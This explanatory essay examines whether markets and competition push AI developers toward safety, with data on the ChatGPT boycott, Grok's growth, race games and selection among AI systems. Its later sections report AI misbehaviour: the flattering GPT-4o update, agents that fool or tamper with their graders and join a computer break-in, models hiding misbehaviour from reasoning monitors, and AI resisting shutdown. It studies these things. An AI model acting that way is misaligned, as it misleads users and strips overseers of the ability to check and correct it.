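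Customers reacted quickly to OpenAI's deal with the US Department of War. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports, using figures from the app-data firm Sensor Tower, that nearly four times as many Americans removed the ChatGPT app on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Anthropic's Claude reached first place in US app downloads, as Axios also reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

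The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Its daily US users fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but that left only 2% fewer than a week earlier. Its mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so Claude could grow very quickly while taking few of ChatGPT's users. The campaign group QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. That count includes people who only pledged to leave or shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its more than 900 million weekly users.

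ChatGPT was already losing its share of users before the boycott, so whether the boycott lasted has to be judged against that decline. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly series from a second app-data firm, tracks each app's share of the people using chatbot apps on a given day in the United States. ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026 as new competitors arrived. The table shows what happened next. February represents the period before the boycott, which began on the last day of that month.

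| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini (Google) | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 25.2% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | 25% | nearly 4% |
| April | 38.1% | about 25% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT lost about two percentage points a month both in the year before the dispute and between February and April. If the boycott had driven away many users for good, the decline should have become steeper. ChatGPT reached one billion monthly users worldwide in May, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026).

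Claude's share grew by about nine points over the same two months, more than twice what ChatGPT lost, so smaller apps must have lost share too. Some of Claude's growth probably came from customers rewarding the refusal of the Pentagon's terms, but it is hard to say how much. Its share had already more than doubled in February, before the boycott. In its March edition, Apptopia attributed the growth mainly to a better product and advertising, and noted that the app had been climbing since late January. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* lists the dispute, new products and viral marketing as causes, and dates the steepest rise in paying subscribers to late January and February.

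Much of the gain lasted. Claude's share reached 16.6% in July and slipped to 14.4% in August, when Apptopia also found that monthly downloads were 57% below their March high. The August share was still about eleven times its December level. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that roughly 75% more people paid for Claude in June than in January, based on card payments by 28 million US consumers.

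So the developer that refused seems to have gained more than the developer that agreed lost. This still supports the argument for market discipline, since rewarding careful developers can be as effective as punishing careless ones. But Claude was a small product with a lot of room to grow, and millions of people first heard of it during a public quarrel with the government. In a Pew Research Center survey taken the week before, only 6% of US adults had ever used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT (*ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026). A developer can't count on such publicity each time it turns down a contract.

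### Grok's growth during a scandal

A month earlier, in January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI had faced a scandal over clear harm to third parties. Users of its chatbot Grok were turning photographs of real people, including minors, into near-nude images and posting them on Musk's social network X.

Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reports that Grok's US market share rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026) noted that downloads surged as news broke that the bot would undress people in pictures on request. X then stopped Grok's account on the network from producing such pictures, but Reuters found that the separate Grok chatbot still made them.

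The scandal may not have caused the growth. Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, thought the main reason was promotion on X, which puts Grok in its menu and includes it in some paid subscriptions. Grok's share had also been growing throughout 2025, from 1.9% that January. Still, some people must have come for the images, as drivers go to a lenient garage to pass inspection. The international outcry caused no visible loss of users while it lasted.

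Apptopia reported in July that Grok's daily US users had fallen by 28.2% between April and early summer, with casual users leaving and frequent ones staying. If users left out of disgust, they took months to do so. Product quality explains the pattern at least as well, because Grok's competitors were improving during those months and its downloads picked up again in August, when xAI released a new version.

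### Hidden defects and the cost of leaving

Users of ChatGPT and Grok could object to the Pentagon deal and the images because both were front-page news. Digiday wrote of the February dispute that the public was responding to "the fight it can see — not the fine print it can't". Customers can tell whether a chatbot is slow or gives wrong answers about a familiar subject, but they have no way to check whether it would help someone plan an attack or whether the developer cut its tests short.

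The accounting study shows how much deterrence depends on the chance of exposure. For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus another $3.08. If shareholders keep the false dollar when nobody finds out, cheating is profitable on average whenever the chance of exposure is below about 25%, even though the reputational loss is large. All 585 firms in the study had been caught, and Karpoff and colleagues say that no solid figure exists for how many firms cheated without being caught. There is no such figure for AI developers that neglect safety either.

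Customers may also object to changes that a developer considers improvements. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in 2025 for paying users who missed its style.

A customer who does discover a problem still has to leave. Trying another chatbot is easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 people who use AI, found that only 17.6% had kept to a single platform over six months. But Apptopia found that 86% of Americans who used chatbot apps used just one, counting only apps that a person opened at least five times in a month.

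The same firm studied people who downloaded a second chatbot. In three of the four pairings, they kept using the new app and spent more time in the old one. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. This is the clearest sign in the data that ChatGPT's customers can be drawn away, but the change is much smaller than one would expect from a download chart.

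The people who use AI most are even less likely to respond by giving it up altogether, so developers have most to fear from angering the customers who depend on them least. Apptopia found that between December 2025 and April 2026, about 68% of heavy users were still heavy users a month later and practically none had stopped. Half of occasional users stopped in any given month, though about a quarter of all lapsed users came back the next month.

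Barriers to switching weaken market discipline, but the New York garages with loyal customers suggest that they can also protect outsiders. Similarly, a developer whose users are unlikely to leave risks losing less business by refusing a harmful request than a newcomer that needs every user it can get. Making it easier to switch would therefore help customers avoid harm to themselves, but it would also leave other people less protected from harm that customers want.

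Customers who cannot tell careful developers from careless ones may turn against all of them. Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 share filing that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). There was already some general hostility to AI that summer, much of it about data centres. August downloads of the eight largest US chatbots were 28.3% below their March high, but Apptopia doubted that a backlash was the cause, since the number of users was still growing year on year.

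## How competition for speed changes a developer's choices

Even a developer that expects customers and courts to punish it will release a dangerous system if it expects to gain more from an early release than the punishment will cost. In the earlier example of a developer that skips a round of tests, the gain was the $10 million that the tests would have cost. The gain can be much larger in a race, because the first developer to release may win customers and investment that would otherwise have gone to a rival. The third premise, that carelessness costs a developer more than it earns, therefore depends on how much being first is worth.

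### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, use a game simple enough to work through by hand. Two companies develop a technology over several rounds, and in each round both choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves a company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. Each round also pays the company a small sum:

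| The company's choice | If its rival is safe | If its rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

These numbers come from dividing an income of 4 between the companies in proportion to their speed, then subtracting 1 from a safe company's share for the cost of its precautions. If only one company is unsafe, it earns 2.4, while its safe rival earns 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after that cost.

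From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100. If the two companies are tied, they split it.

A company earns more in every round by developing unsafely, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one, and it also develops faster. Two unsafe companies earn more per round than two safe ones.

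The only reason for caution is that a company that wins or ties may suffer a setback at the end that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of this is a maximum risk, *r*, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company was unsafe. If *r* is 60%, a winner that was unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 20% chance of losing everything. A company that loses the race faces no setback.

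To see how large *r* must be to make safety pay, suppose each company is either always safe or always unsafe. Over nine rounds:

- Two safe companies each expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59.
- Two unsafe companies each expect (1 − *r*)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − *r*).
- An unsafe company with a safe rival expects (1 − *r*)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − *r*), and the rival gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.

| Maximum risk of a setback | The more profitable choice | Would both earn more if both were safe? |
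|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Unsafe, whatever the rival does | No |
| 13% to 51.5% | Unsafe, whatever the rival does | Yes |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | The same as the rival | Yes |
| Above 92.1% | Safe, whatever the rival does | Yes |

When the risk is between 13% and 51.5%, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by being unsafe, but both end up worse off than if they had both been safe. Above 51.5%, a company will be safe if it expects its rival to be safe. If it expects its rival to be unsafe, it will be safe only when the risk is above 92.1%, because below that level even a small chance of keeping half the prize is better than certain defeat.

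A company can also take a single shortcut. Against a rival that is always safe, one unsafe round puts it half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. Its expected earnings before any setback are 110.4, so the shortcut would be unprofitable only if it had at least about a 47% chance of ruining the company. Under the game's rules, one unsafe round in nine carries only a 10% chance of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90%. When companies could react to each other, unconditional safety was therefore not stable at any of the three risk levels that Fernández Domingos and Han studied. At the 90% level, the stable strategy was to start safe and then copy the rival.

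The setback in the game takes away everything a company has earned, so the loss grows with the prize. Ordinary damages depend on the victim's loss, however much the developer earned. If the game had a fixed fine instead, the expected fine would have to exceed 62.6 (half the prize plus 12.6) before an always-safe company earned more than an always-unsafe one. With a 10% chance of paying, the fine itself would have to exceed 626, about five times the winner's total earnings. If the prize were 1,000, the expected fine would have to exceed 512.6. Damages that deter carelessness in a small market may fail to deter it in a large one, even if the harm is the same.

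### Earlier models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first well-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful, and each can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. Additional teams make a disaster more likely, and so does greater enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more to success than skill does. The paper also found, to its authors' surprise, that the danger increases as the teams know more about one another.

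Later work supports the result about the number of teams but complicates the one about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed, and one by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. The results about information probably differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions only once. They learn from news of a close rival only that they can take few precautions without falling behind. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can also use such news to check that a rival is holding back.

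*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents the evolutionary model from which the 2026 game was developed. In the model, companies copy more successful companies, as Alchian expected them to. The paper compares the behaviour that spreads with the behaviour that would give the companies the highest average payoff. Regulation can help only where the two behaviours differ.

In a short race, whether to enforce safety depends on the risk of a setback. At intermediate risks, unsafe development spreads although everyone would do better with safety, so enforcing safety helps. At low risks, unsafe development spreads and everyone does better with it, so enforcing safety does harm. In a long race, the chance of getting caught matters more, and under some conditions companies become too cautious and a regulator should encourage them to take risks. *Artificial Intelligence Development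 Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a follow-up on companies with unequal influence, also stresses that which behaviour to promote depends on the length of the race.

The 2026 game also has a zone of harmful regulation. At a maximum risk of 10%, two unsafe companies have an expected payoff of 61.2 each and two safe ones 59 each, so a rule that forced both to be safe would lower each company's expected payoff by 2.2. But these games include only the developers, and no payoff counts injuries to bystanders. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a review that covers the race models, equates "population social welfare" with what is best for this population of developers. The result is a reasonable warning against regulating products that mostly endanger their makers, but it has little bearing on third-party harm.

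### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han also had people play the game online, each in the role of a company. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished. The prize of 100 was worth £2. The table compares how often people chose unsafe development after the first round with an evolutionary model's prediction, as reconstructed by Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

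| Maximum risk of a setback | People in the analysis | Unsafe choices by people | Unsafe choices in the evolutionary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 1.9% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would make safer choices at 90% than at 60%, but there was practically no difference (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations). They also expected a person's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe choices, and it did not. At 90%, a pair who always chose unsafe could expect to earn about 14 pence each from the race, compared with £1.18 each for a pair who always chose safe, yet people still chose unsafe more than half the time.

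People chose the unsafe option more often at a 10% risk than at the higher risks, by about a third of a standard deviation. But some of this difference may come from who took part. The researchers added the 10% group months after the other two, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the others. The difference was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

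The paper's main findings come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing these results. The clearest finding is that people responded to their rivals. Their odds of making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, has weaker support. When both players had just made safe choices, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, and correspondingly higher for each step behind. This association was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.11). When the player had just made an unsafe choice and the rival a safe one, the estimated association was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting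 these associations as causal.

If real developers respond to rivals as the participants did, one developer's shortcut makes other developers more likely to take shortcuts, so preventing the first also prevents some of the harm from the others. The finding that higher risks did not make participants act more safely is harder to apply to real developers, because participants could lose no more than a few pounds, and a company facing ruin has lawyers and directors to warn it of the danger.

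### Language models in the race

Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models, with 60 players per model, and compared the first five rounds with the human data. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People chose it 56% of the time. The three Gemini models chose it most often, at 73% to 83%.

People differed from one another far more than players from the same model did. The researchers sorted players' moves into eleven common patterns. Humans showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's players fell into just three. A model with an extreme policy can also have a moderate average. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was low and in almost none when it was high, so it reacted to the penalty much more sharply than people did.

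Unsafe choices did not rise steadily as more players joined the race. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The trials were small, and adding players also changed the payoffs.

The models may not have understood the game well. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race, and it got only 17% of expected payoff calculations right. The researchers did not report the same test for the other seven. Telling a model that it represented a risk-loving executive instead of a risk-averse one also raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results are therefore poor evidence about how companies behave. They are more relevant to a company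 that lets an AI agent help decide when to release a product, because one sentence in the agent's instructions might affect the decision more than the size of the penalty.

### Users who check

The race game has no customers who can refuse an unsafe product. *Trust or Check* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models such customers, but without a race between developers. A developer meets the same user ten times and gains 4 each time the user adopts its system. Acting safely lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5 each time, and acting unsafely brings a penalty instead. Users can adopt without checking, stay away, or give up some of their own payoff to check what the developer did and leave if it was unsafe. Some users check every time until they have seen three safe results in a row, and then check only a quarter of the time.

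Suppose the penalty is 0.1, much less than the cost of safety. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks, and a safe one earns 3.5. But a user who checks leaves the unsafe developer after the first round, which lowers its average from that user to 0.39 a round. If about 12% of users check and the rest adopt blindly, safety is more profitable, so a minority who check can protect the users who don't.

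Checking seems pointless to users once every developer is safe. In Bashir and colleagues' simulations with the 0.1 penalty, developers became and stayed safe when the cost of checking was low. When the cost was 0.5, users checked less, developers exploited this, and users started checking more again, in repeated cycles. When it was 1, developers became unsafe and users eventually stopped using the technology. Simulated users who learned from their own trial and error kept developers safe at a checking cost of 1, but not at 2.

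If the penalty is larger than the cost of safety, safety no longer depends on users' vigilance, because an unsafe developer earns less even from users who never check. If the penalty is smaller and unsafe systems still benefit their users, the model has another stable outcome, in which everyone uses unsafe AI. The electroplater's customers were in the same position. User checks can replace penalties only for harm that users can detect and want to avoid.

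### How much the results depend on the rules

An obvious objection to all these games is that the payoffs their designers chose determine the result. If unsafe work is 50% faster than safe work and the winner takes everything, it's no surprise that companies cut corners. Some modellers partly agree. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) write in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races and neglect users and wider society. They add that several AI systems may coexist, as open and proprietary models do, and that developers can share safety benchmarks or test one another's systems.

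Incentives change sharply if the companies in the 2026 game instead divide the prize in proportion to their progress, so that an unsafe company with a safe rival gets 60 of the 100 and the rival gets 40. The risk above which a company prefers to stay safe falls from 51.5% to about 28% if its rival is safe, and from 92.1% to about 33% if its rival is unsafe. With a fixed fine, the expected amount needed to deter unsafe development falls from 62.6 to 22.6. Unsafe development is still more profitable when risks are low, but a realistic penalty is much more likely to work.

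The market for chatbot apps seems to have room for several winners, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have substantial shares. But developers may be competing for a larger prize than a share of that market. If they believe that the first company to build a far more capable AI will dominate the economy, they will act as though the winner takes everything, even if they are wrong.

Another assumption, that the setback falls entirely on the company that took the risk, makes the game too favourable to safety. Hanson similarly argues that failures mostly hurt an AI's makers and their customers. If outsiders bore part of the harm, unsafe development would be more attractive at every level of risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates this effect from impatience and the wish to beat a rival, which also encourage racing. Liability can make a developer pay for harm to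 outsiders, but it does not make the developer more patient or the prize smaller.

Profit-seeking companies can also slow down without government intervention, at least in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). The paper examines Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow AI capabilities development so that safety research could catch up. In the model, two firms continually choose how fast to advance. Once the leading system is more capable than current safety methods can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap between capabilities and safety. If the firms are level and this gap is small, both pause. If it is already large, both race, presumably because safety would take too long to catch up. This can happen even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI. Self-interest can therefore restrain competitors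 that fear the same disaster, provided they act early.

### Safety work that sells and safety work that does not

The games also assume that safety only slows a developer down. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the 2013 model, a reader objected that teams need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. If so, a careless developer may not be faster, because customers will not use what it builds.

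In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025) accepts that competition can reward developers for fixing common failures. For example, chatbots sometimes invent facts, and a developer that solved this problem would win over businesses that are reluctant to use chatbots for important work. In economic models of product safety, firms whose products are close substitutes may even spend too much on safety to win one another's customers.

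Trout argues that work to prevent rare catastrophes wins developers little business, because customers can't see the benefit. Much of this work is basic research, which developers have to pay for in advance and competitors can often copy. When more firms share a market, each has fewer sales over which to spread that cost.

Trout's evidence that developers neglect these risks is suggestive. He cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's closure of the team it had set up to control future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the question gave biased AI decisions as an example of safety research, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. But these are opinions and individual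 cases, and none measures how much competition reduces developers' spending on safety. Trout also works for a company that insures AI risks, and he proposes compulsory insurance as the remedy.

In his account, start-ups are under pressure even without a winner-takes-all prize. When he wrote, investors had valued OpenAI at about 75 times its annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, which made sense only if both companies grew very quickly. OpenAI had spent roughly one and a half times its revenue on research and development in the previous year. A company in that position needs new investment to survive, and it may not get any if it falls behind. Its managers are likely to worry more about a competitor's next release than about a lawsuit over a disaster that will probably never happen.

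## Selection among AI systems themselves

Selection among AI systems avoids two of the obstacles to selection among firms, because there are many more systems than developers and they are replaced much faster. A developer can stay in business for years while replacing its systems every few months, so selection can act on the systems even where it hardly affects the companies. A developer that loses users to a rival's model still has to copy whatever made that model popular or accept a smaller business. This pressure could make AI safer without any company closing if people keep the systems that treat everyone well, but it pushes developers towards harm if people keep systems that only seem helpful or that help them at other people's expense.

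### How AI systems meet the conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and unequal copying) do not require genes. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three.

AI systems differ because developers train many candidate models and businesses fine-tune them, or train them further, for particular jobs. New models resemble old ones because developers reuse data, methods and sometimes the old model itself. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can carry traits from one company's models to another's. Developers run more copies of the models users prefer and retire the others. In an earlier example from Hendrycks, users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for browsers such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology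 as Chrome.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) count each cycle of training and release, which lasts three months to a year, as one generation. A trait that lets its carriers leave 20% more copies per generation needs about 25 generations to spread from 1% of a population to half of it. That takes 6 to 25 years among AI systems but more than 600 years among humans, so biological evolution in humans is far too slow to matter here.

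Selection also happens within a single development cycle, because training repeatedly adjusts a model in whatever direction improves its score. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares training to natural selection because it strengthens useful patterns and weakens the rest. If the score comes from people's ratings, a developer can select for what raters like before any customer has had a chance to leave.

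### Breeding or blind selection

The hopeful argument is that people select which AI systems survive. Breeders let gentle dogs reproduce and killed or isolated those that attacked people, and over many generations dogs became tame. In the same way, people copy AI systems that serve them and discard those that don't. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that we need not worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate humanity, because selection for usefulness makes AI submissive.

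Hendrycks bases the opposite conclusion on two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armies under competitive pressure will let AI make decisions and stop checking them. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own traits at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require selfish intentions. For example, male lions that kill another male's cubs leave more offspring whether or not they intend to.

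Hendrycks's clearest example is the instructions companies give their AI agents. A responsible company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when this is profitable and nobody is likely to notice. It will therefore tend to earn more, so other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects systems to spread for similar reasons if they seem more useful than they are or if their owners find them hard to switch off. A few developers who build considerate systems would not prevent this, because less considerate systems would outcompete theirs.

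He argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the shift from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules engineers could inspect, to systems that learn for themselves and are hard to understand. That shift shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that customers prefer agents that break the law.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that selection applies to AI. He then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. At present, people decide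 which AI systems to build, release and retire. Engineers also make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from competitors, which makes the process less like evolution in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich do not claim that breeding guarantees safety, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, blind selection would favour systems that resist being switched off.

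An AI system might behave well only while people are choosing among systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair answer to the fear that evolution will give AI a drive to dominate, but not to the example of the lawbreaking agent, which needs no secret motive. Its owner rewards good results without looking at how the agent got them, so methods that nobody sees spread along with the results. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that human breeders can act "only on external and visible characters".

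They set aside a separate argument that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to preserve itself and gather resources, even without evolution. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

Boudry and Friederich's main evidence that competition can make a dangerous technology safer comes from aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, costly settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy, despite predictions that competing operators would neglect safety. But regulation probably explains more of the nuclear record than customers' choices do, because a household gains little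 protection by buying its electricity from a safer reactor, whereas a passenger who chooses a careless airline may die in a crash. This is consistent with Boudry and Friederich's broader argument, since they expect competition to preserve safety only where consumers, regulators or liability law reward it.

They also concede that AI is harder to regulate than either technology. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, whereas a general AI system has countless uses and engineers understand little of how it works inside. Plant breeders long had a similarly poor understanding of their plants, and some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

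### What audiences select

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of selection by an audience. They gave two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

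For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, each commented on both messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then compared the trained models with the originals on new material and had GPT-4o check the messages for deception and other harmful content.

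In their main results, a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The sales and votes were choices made by a simulated audience. A 6.3% gain in sales means that this audience chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's about 56.3% of the time, instead of half the time. The sales and election figures combine results from different training runs. The table instead pairs each gain with the change in deception from the same run, using the version that included the audience's comments.

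| Task and model | Gain in wins over the original model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |

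Deception rose in five of the six cases, but usually by little in absolute terms. Llama's 14% increase in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The one large increase was Qwen's on social media, about 31 more false posts per thousand. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, so winning an audience does not always require deceiving it. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly won more often, which suggests that something in the training other than the pursuit of sales may have contributed to the deception.

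El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches, one by the original Llama model and one by the trained version. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the simulated buyers had predicted real people's tastes fairly well, at least for this model and task.

The most important fact for interpreting the experiment is probably that the simulated buyers saw only the two pitches. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The buyers never received the case, so they couldn't inspect it, return it or leave a bad review, as a real customer might. The experiment therefore shows the effect of selection when choosers cannot check a claim and suffer nothing if it is false. That is a poor model of repeated purchases of a simple product, but a better one of political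 messages and news posts, where readers rarely check the facts and other people bear much of the harm.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI selected a harmful update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT with hundreds of millions of users, partly because users liked the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it made the model too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

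OpenAI had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Users' preferences also helped the update pass its final review. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery before release. Managers chose to rely on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

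OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours.

User feedback helped create GPT‑4o's sycophancy and later helped reveal it. A person rating one answer notices that it is pleasant, but the harm from constant agreement may appear only after many conversations, or when somebody compares them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company also promised to treat problems such as deception and flattery as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

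The episode supports both sides of the argument about breeding. OpenAI controlled which version it copied and could discard a bad one within days, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. Yet the harm came from selecting for what pleased users. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also warns that a submissive AI may confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which gave no figures for how much the ratings contributed or how many people the update hurt.

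### Graders that systems can fool

The GPT-4o update did well because its evaluators mistook agreeable answers for good ones. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, examines what happens if such mistakes continue over many generations. In his model, AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each successor gets. A system's score is the sum of two parts:

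score = credit for real ability + credit gained by deceiving the evaluators.

In Harris's model, the more deceptive of two equally able systems always scores higher and leaves more descendants, so deception remains an advantage however able the systems become. Harris proves that the population approaches the highest achievable level of both traits. The proof assumes that scores have an upper limit and that every system has some minimum chance of leaving an exact copy that keeps copying itself. It also assumes that ability and deception evolve independently. Deception might not be an advantage if it took effort away from useful work, or if evaluators sometimes caught and punished it.

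Harris suggests judging systems by automatic tests instead of human opinion, so that fooling people brings no advantage. Systems could still find ways to score well without doing the job. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion to Lo and Zhao's paper, notes that evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve by repeated variation and selection, are known to exploit their scoring rules in unintended ways. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

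Heavier penalties do not always stop misbehaviour. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) that penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. In Lo and Zhao's model, real compliance prevails only when penalties are strong enough to make bad behaviour unprofitable but not so strong that faking compliance or evading control becomes the better option. If a court or regulator raises penalties without improving detection, violations may therefore become better hidden.

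### Seeing the harm and bearing it

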